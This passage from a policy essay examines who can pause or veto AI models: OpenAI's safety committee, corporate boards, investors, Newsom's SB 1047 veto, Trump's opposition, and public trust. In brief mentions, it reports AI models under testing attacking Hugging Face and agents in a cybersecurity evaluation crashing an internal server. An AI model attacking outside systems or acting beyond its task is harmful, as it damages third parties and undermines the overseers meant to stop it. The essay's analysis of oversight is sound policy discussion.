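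The committee's power over training and internal use is less clear. The agreement promises it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which covers development as well as deployment. But the only halt the agreement names is to releases, and OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the approval right. This uncertainty matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

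The committee's independence is also limited. In September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but with about a month left OpenAI had not named one. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

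The foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the attorney general can take the dispute to a court in San Francisco, so an elected official can help enforce part of OpenAI's internal veto.

### How boards and markets discipline a company

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but the employees could make the removal worthless by leaving.

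Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard, call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode it the following year by giving the licensee permanent rights. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors also set back their own cause, because Altman stayed while the directors most concerned about safety left.

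The two failures suggest that a board needs support from employees and investors to enforce an unpopular stop. A board may find that support more easily for delaying one model by two weeks than for dismissing a popular chief executive. Two failures do not establish a rule, however, and Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission this kind of power over investors.

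Financial markets can punish recklessness, but often do so after the damage is done. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise such issues at Meta's annual meetings, but they could not force a change because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. Anthropic's public shareholders are in a similar position on general matters, although the trust gives Anthropic a check that Meta lacks.

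Investors may not want a stricter company. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told DT Next that few of the investment managers who called him before the company's listing asked about its governance. Anthropic also has large bills whether or not it pauses. Mowshowitz quotes a report that it owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. That averages at least $45 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September.

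Anthropic's existing models would keep earning money during a pause on new releases. But the longer the pause lasted, the more customers could move to rivals while Anthropic's costs stayed the same. Its shares rose when it paused in November, which suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay, but they have not yet faced one that lasted a year.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

The veto of California's SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, is the clearest example of an elected official blocking a law that could have stopped AI models. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an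 unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

California's SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 2026 and let the state's attorney general sue. A court could have ordered a developer to stop breaking the law, so the bill would have given the state a way to force a pause.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and said this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model while ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

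Newsom's first objection is reasonable, since a threshold based on computing power misses dangerous models below it. But that supports covering more models, not leaving the largest ones without binding rules. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A crude threshold does less harm when companies' duties are light, which may be why he accepted it the second time.

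California's legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Senate had passed the final bill 30 to 9, three votes more than the 27 needed for an override. The Assembly had passed it 48 to 16, six votes short of the required 54, but another 16 members had not voted, so an override was mathematically possible. However, lawmakers had finished their regular session a month earlier and did not return to attempt one. The legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

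SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the requirement for a full shutdown. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. Newsom's veto therefore delayed regulation by a year and also let him decide how strong the next bill could be.

### Trump's response to the calls for a slowdown

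When Amodei and other AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump made it clear that he would oppose a pause bill, although he had none to veto. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. The same day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call.

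His question misses the companies' stated reason, that each would slow down if its rivals had to do the same. A rule that applied to all of them would not necessarily bankrupt any of them. A fairer objection would be that such a rule would protect today's leading companies from new competitors.

Trump's second remark defends the president's discretion over when to stop AI models. His administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three months earlier, so he was not opposed to every stop. He rejected a limit that Congress would set in advance and that he could not waive. On this view the safeguard is the president's judgement, so the level of caution would depend on who holds the office.

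Speaker Mike Johnson supported him but gave companies the main role, saying they could "self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to. This lets a developer pause but doesn't require its rivals to do the same, which is the situation the companies had asked the government to change.

If a president announces opposition to a bill early, its sponsors may weaken it or not introduce it, and members of the president's party may decide that a vote isn't worth the trouble. This informal veto requires no written objections and leaves Congress nothing to override.

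### Whether elections make a veto accountable

Voters cannot remove Newsom or Trump at the next election over these decisions. Newsom was in his second and last term when he vetoed SB 1047, and the Constitution bars Trump from a third. Both still have reasons to care about public opinion, such as their parties' prospects and their own reputations. Californians can also recall a governor before the term ends, although a 2021 attempt to recall Newsom failed.

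Even an official who can run again may gain votes from an unpopular veto, because voters judge many issues at once and the veto's supporters may care more about it than its opponents do. Suppose 60% of voters dislike a veto and 40% like it. If 5% of the first group and 10% of the second change their vote because of it, the official loses 3% of the electorate and gains 4%.

The NBC exit poll suggests that AI and data centres influenced many votes in November, but it does not separate fear of a catastrophe from anger about electricity bills. Voters also had the economy and the war with Iran to consider. They gave Democrats control of Congress, but Trump can veto legislation until January 2029.

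Companies can try to influence who holds these vetoes. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Donations don't prove that an official changed position, but they weaken the argument that an elected official is a fully independent check on AI companies.

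A more basic problem is that voters can punish an official for allowing a disaster but cannot undo it. Elections are a better check on pauses, because voters who think a pause has lasted too long can elect people who will end it.

### Whom the public trusts

Americans have little confidence in either companies or government to manage AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively.

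Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. In a Pew survey in spring 2025, after Trump had returned to office, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%). People who would give a president a veto today may therefore want to revoke it after the next election.

These surveys predate the attacks of 2026, and neither included a question about who should be able to order or block a pause. Someone can distrust the government's rules and still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. A better survey would describe a particular case, such as a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, and have people choose among the developer, an agency, Congress and a court. It would also need a question about who should be able to end the pause, since respondents might choose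 a different body for that.

### Emergency stops and long pauses

A company has better information and can act faster when an emergency stop is needed, but OpenAI's conduct before the July attack shows why this isn't enough. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

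An official acting through an agency should therefore also be able to order a short stop, which would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. The company could still stop first, but it could not block the official's order by refusing.

Elected officials have a stronger claim than companies to control a long pause, because they can bind every developer in their jurisdiction. A company should still be free to withhold its own model for as long as it likes, but the public cannot rely on it to do so while rivals take its customers. A president can block a bill that most of Congress supports, so a long pause is safer if it rests on an existing statute than if it needs a new one.

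If OpenAI's committee published a record of its delays showing that it had held back an important model for months against management's wishes, internal vetoes would deserve more trust during a long pause. Independent tests of the models that officials stop could show whether their emergency orders are usually justified. If surveys found that many voters had changed their vote over a specific decision on AI safety, the claim that elections hold officials accountable would be much stronger.
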